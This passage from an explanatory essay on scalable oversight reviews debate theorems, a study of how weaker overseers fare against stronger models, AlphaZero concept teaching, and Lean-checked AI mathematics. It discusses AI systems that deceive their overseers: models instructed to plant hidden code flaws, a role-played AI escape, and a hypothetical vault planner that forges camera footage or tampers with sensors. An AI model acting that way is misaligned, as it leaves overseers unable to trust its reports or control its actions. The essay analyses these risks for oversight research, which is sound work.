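Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Mistakes would have to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If those ten are picked at random, each of the 40 has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, so *ρ* is 4. Now suppose a plan for the vault is safe only if all ten of its steps are harmless. One harmful step would make the plan unsafe, and each step has a 1 in 10 chance of being that step, so *ρ* is 10.

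The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times the argument splits into smaller parts. If *d* is 3, this is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the plan. Bob's estimates must be precise enough for rewards this small to matter, and the bound on his work grows with the square of the precision. Other things being equal, the argument about the plan therefore needs about 1,500 times as much work. The bound also includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so in practice each claim could have only a few subclaims.

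If every available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. This is better than accepting forgeries, but an owner might lose many good plans. Researchers also haven't had long to scrutinise the theorem, and the current version corrects an error in the main result of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

The most important requirement for ELK is that Alice can answer every subclaim. A model might assign a high probability to camera tampering because of a pattern it learned from millions of videos, and this conclusion might not break down into smaller reasons. Debate can reveal knowledge that a model can express as an argument with parts people understand. Christiano and colleagues think that debate and amplification would leave ELK unsolved even if every other problem with these methods were overcome, because some of a predictor's knowledge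 may not take this form.

### How far a weaker overseer can stretch

Experiments with language models have given some encouraging results, and judges were often more accurate after reading a debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used games to study how the overseer's chances change as its opponent gets stronger. The stronger side in these games was trying to win, whereas the large models in weak-to-strong training had no instructions to resist their overseers.

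They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is *E*_G and its opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

An overseer that is 400 points worse at a game therefore wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which came from people's comparisons of chatbots. They then estimated how well an overseer would do against a model whose *general* rating was 400 points higher:

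| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

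These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, all four will succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps helped in some games, but that a single step was best in games where the opponent has the advantage when both sides have equal general ability.

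The trends in debate were more encouraging than the success rate. On three of four sets of questions, judges with greater general ability did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, stronger models planted flaws more successfully, but only because their flawed programs more often worked as intended, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

I would expect these numbers to change a good deal with newer models and better games. 

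The models date from early 2025, researchers had told them to be deceptive, and the flaws the models planted were often obvious to people. The models also only acted out an escape, which is very different from escaping. The study's method, which lets developers estimate how quickly an overseer falls behind, is more useful than its exact percentages.

An overseer who can't judge every answer could also restrict what the model does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal techniques, which use statistics to limit error rates. Such limits generally depend on having test cases with known outcomes that resemble the new cases, and the vault's owner has none for invisible thefts.

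### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

People can also learn from examples, without needing an argument. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this on some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through future moves.

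The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected, then looked for the simplest direction that separated them. In symbols, they made the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v* as small as possible, while requiring

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those in a rejected one. They also found positions where the same direction separated good lines from bad ones, to use as examples of the concept.

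Many of these directions were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were no easier to construct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

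Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

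Together, they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to come out ahead after giving up the queen several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

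This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something new from a superhuman system's internal state. But the study had only four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The method also doesn't describe concepts in words, and the researchers' own descriptions of them are tentative.

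Chess may be unusually easy to teach. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already reported many strong correspondences between the network's representations and human chess concepts. The grandmasters were therefore adding to ideas they largely shared with the system. The filter also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

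The experiment partly addresses the worry that explanations take too much work. The earlier version of AlphaZero needed only 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level on a concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. Passing on knowledge can take much less training than discovering it, at least when the student is a network of the same design.

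The larger difficulty for the vault's owner is establishing what counts as a correct answer. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, which made sense because it was trained on the results of games, and the rules of chess determine those results. If the owner learned to agree with a planner trained on how videos look, he might learn to prefer the plans that produce the most convincing forged videos.

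### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an even stricter test than chess. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, so the author's skill, care and honesty don't matter. People need to trust the checker and read the statement of the theorem, but they don't have to understand the proof.

OpenAI provided a large test of this on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts largely produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*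 (2026).

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, assumptions and citations. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae relays a report that outside experts had spotted the error.

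The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the mistakes people found in a day, so there may be more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

Checking those by hand is slow, partly because some are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". The two AI models disagreed, and she would have needed an expert to find out which was right.

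The results are also a real example of discovery outpacing explanation. OpenAI says that an average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, whereas experts can take months or years to review a major proof. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified a number theorist's own work, but he doubted that anybody understood the proof, which mathematicians had not yet checked.

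Checking an answer formally can take much less effort than understanding it. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, which added about a fifth to the time.

But the Navier–Stokes case also shows that people still have to check whether a formal proof matches the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. Even if both turn out to be correct, a reader would have been wrong to assume that checking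 the code also checked the paper.

A mismatch in the statement of a theorem would be more serious. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a short, valid proof, but it would establish only that there are infinitely many odd numbers. People can often check a statement and its definitions, though, even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

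A good checker also makes it much safer to search through many possible answers. If a model tries a million proofs and returns one that Lean accepts, the proof is valid unless Lean itself has a fault. But if the model returns the proof that reviewers find most convincing, it may only look valid, just as the vault owner's planner may find a plan that only looks good. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This would help readers judge how much selection lay behind the results, which would be especially useful for those without a Lean proof.

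### Why the diamond has no proof checker

The truth of a mathematical statement depends only on the statement and its definitions, but the truth of "the diamond is safe" depends on the state of a particular room. A computer can't check the state of a room by checking the steps of an argument.

The owner could write a mathematical model of the vault and ask for a proof that a plan keeps the diamond on its pedestal. But even a flawless proof would apply only to the model. If the model left out the property of transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory, the proof wouldn't rule out that attack. Adding more physics to the model would help, but the owner would still need sensors to check that the real walls, wires and thieves matched it, and a planner can tamper with sensors.

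Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to check the answers. The inhabitants of the Game of Life world could know all three of its rules and still not know which cells are alive, because they see only totals for large blocks. Similarly, the vault's owner could know every law that governs the diamond without knowing where it is.

Formal proofs can still protect parts of the vault. A developer could prove that the camera's software never alters an image, given certain assumptions about the hardware. This would rule out one kind of forgery and leave the owner with fewer things to ask a reporter about, but someone could still put a photograph in front of the lens.
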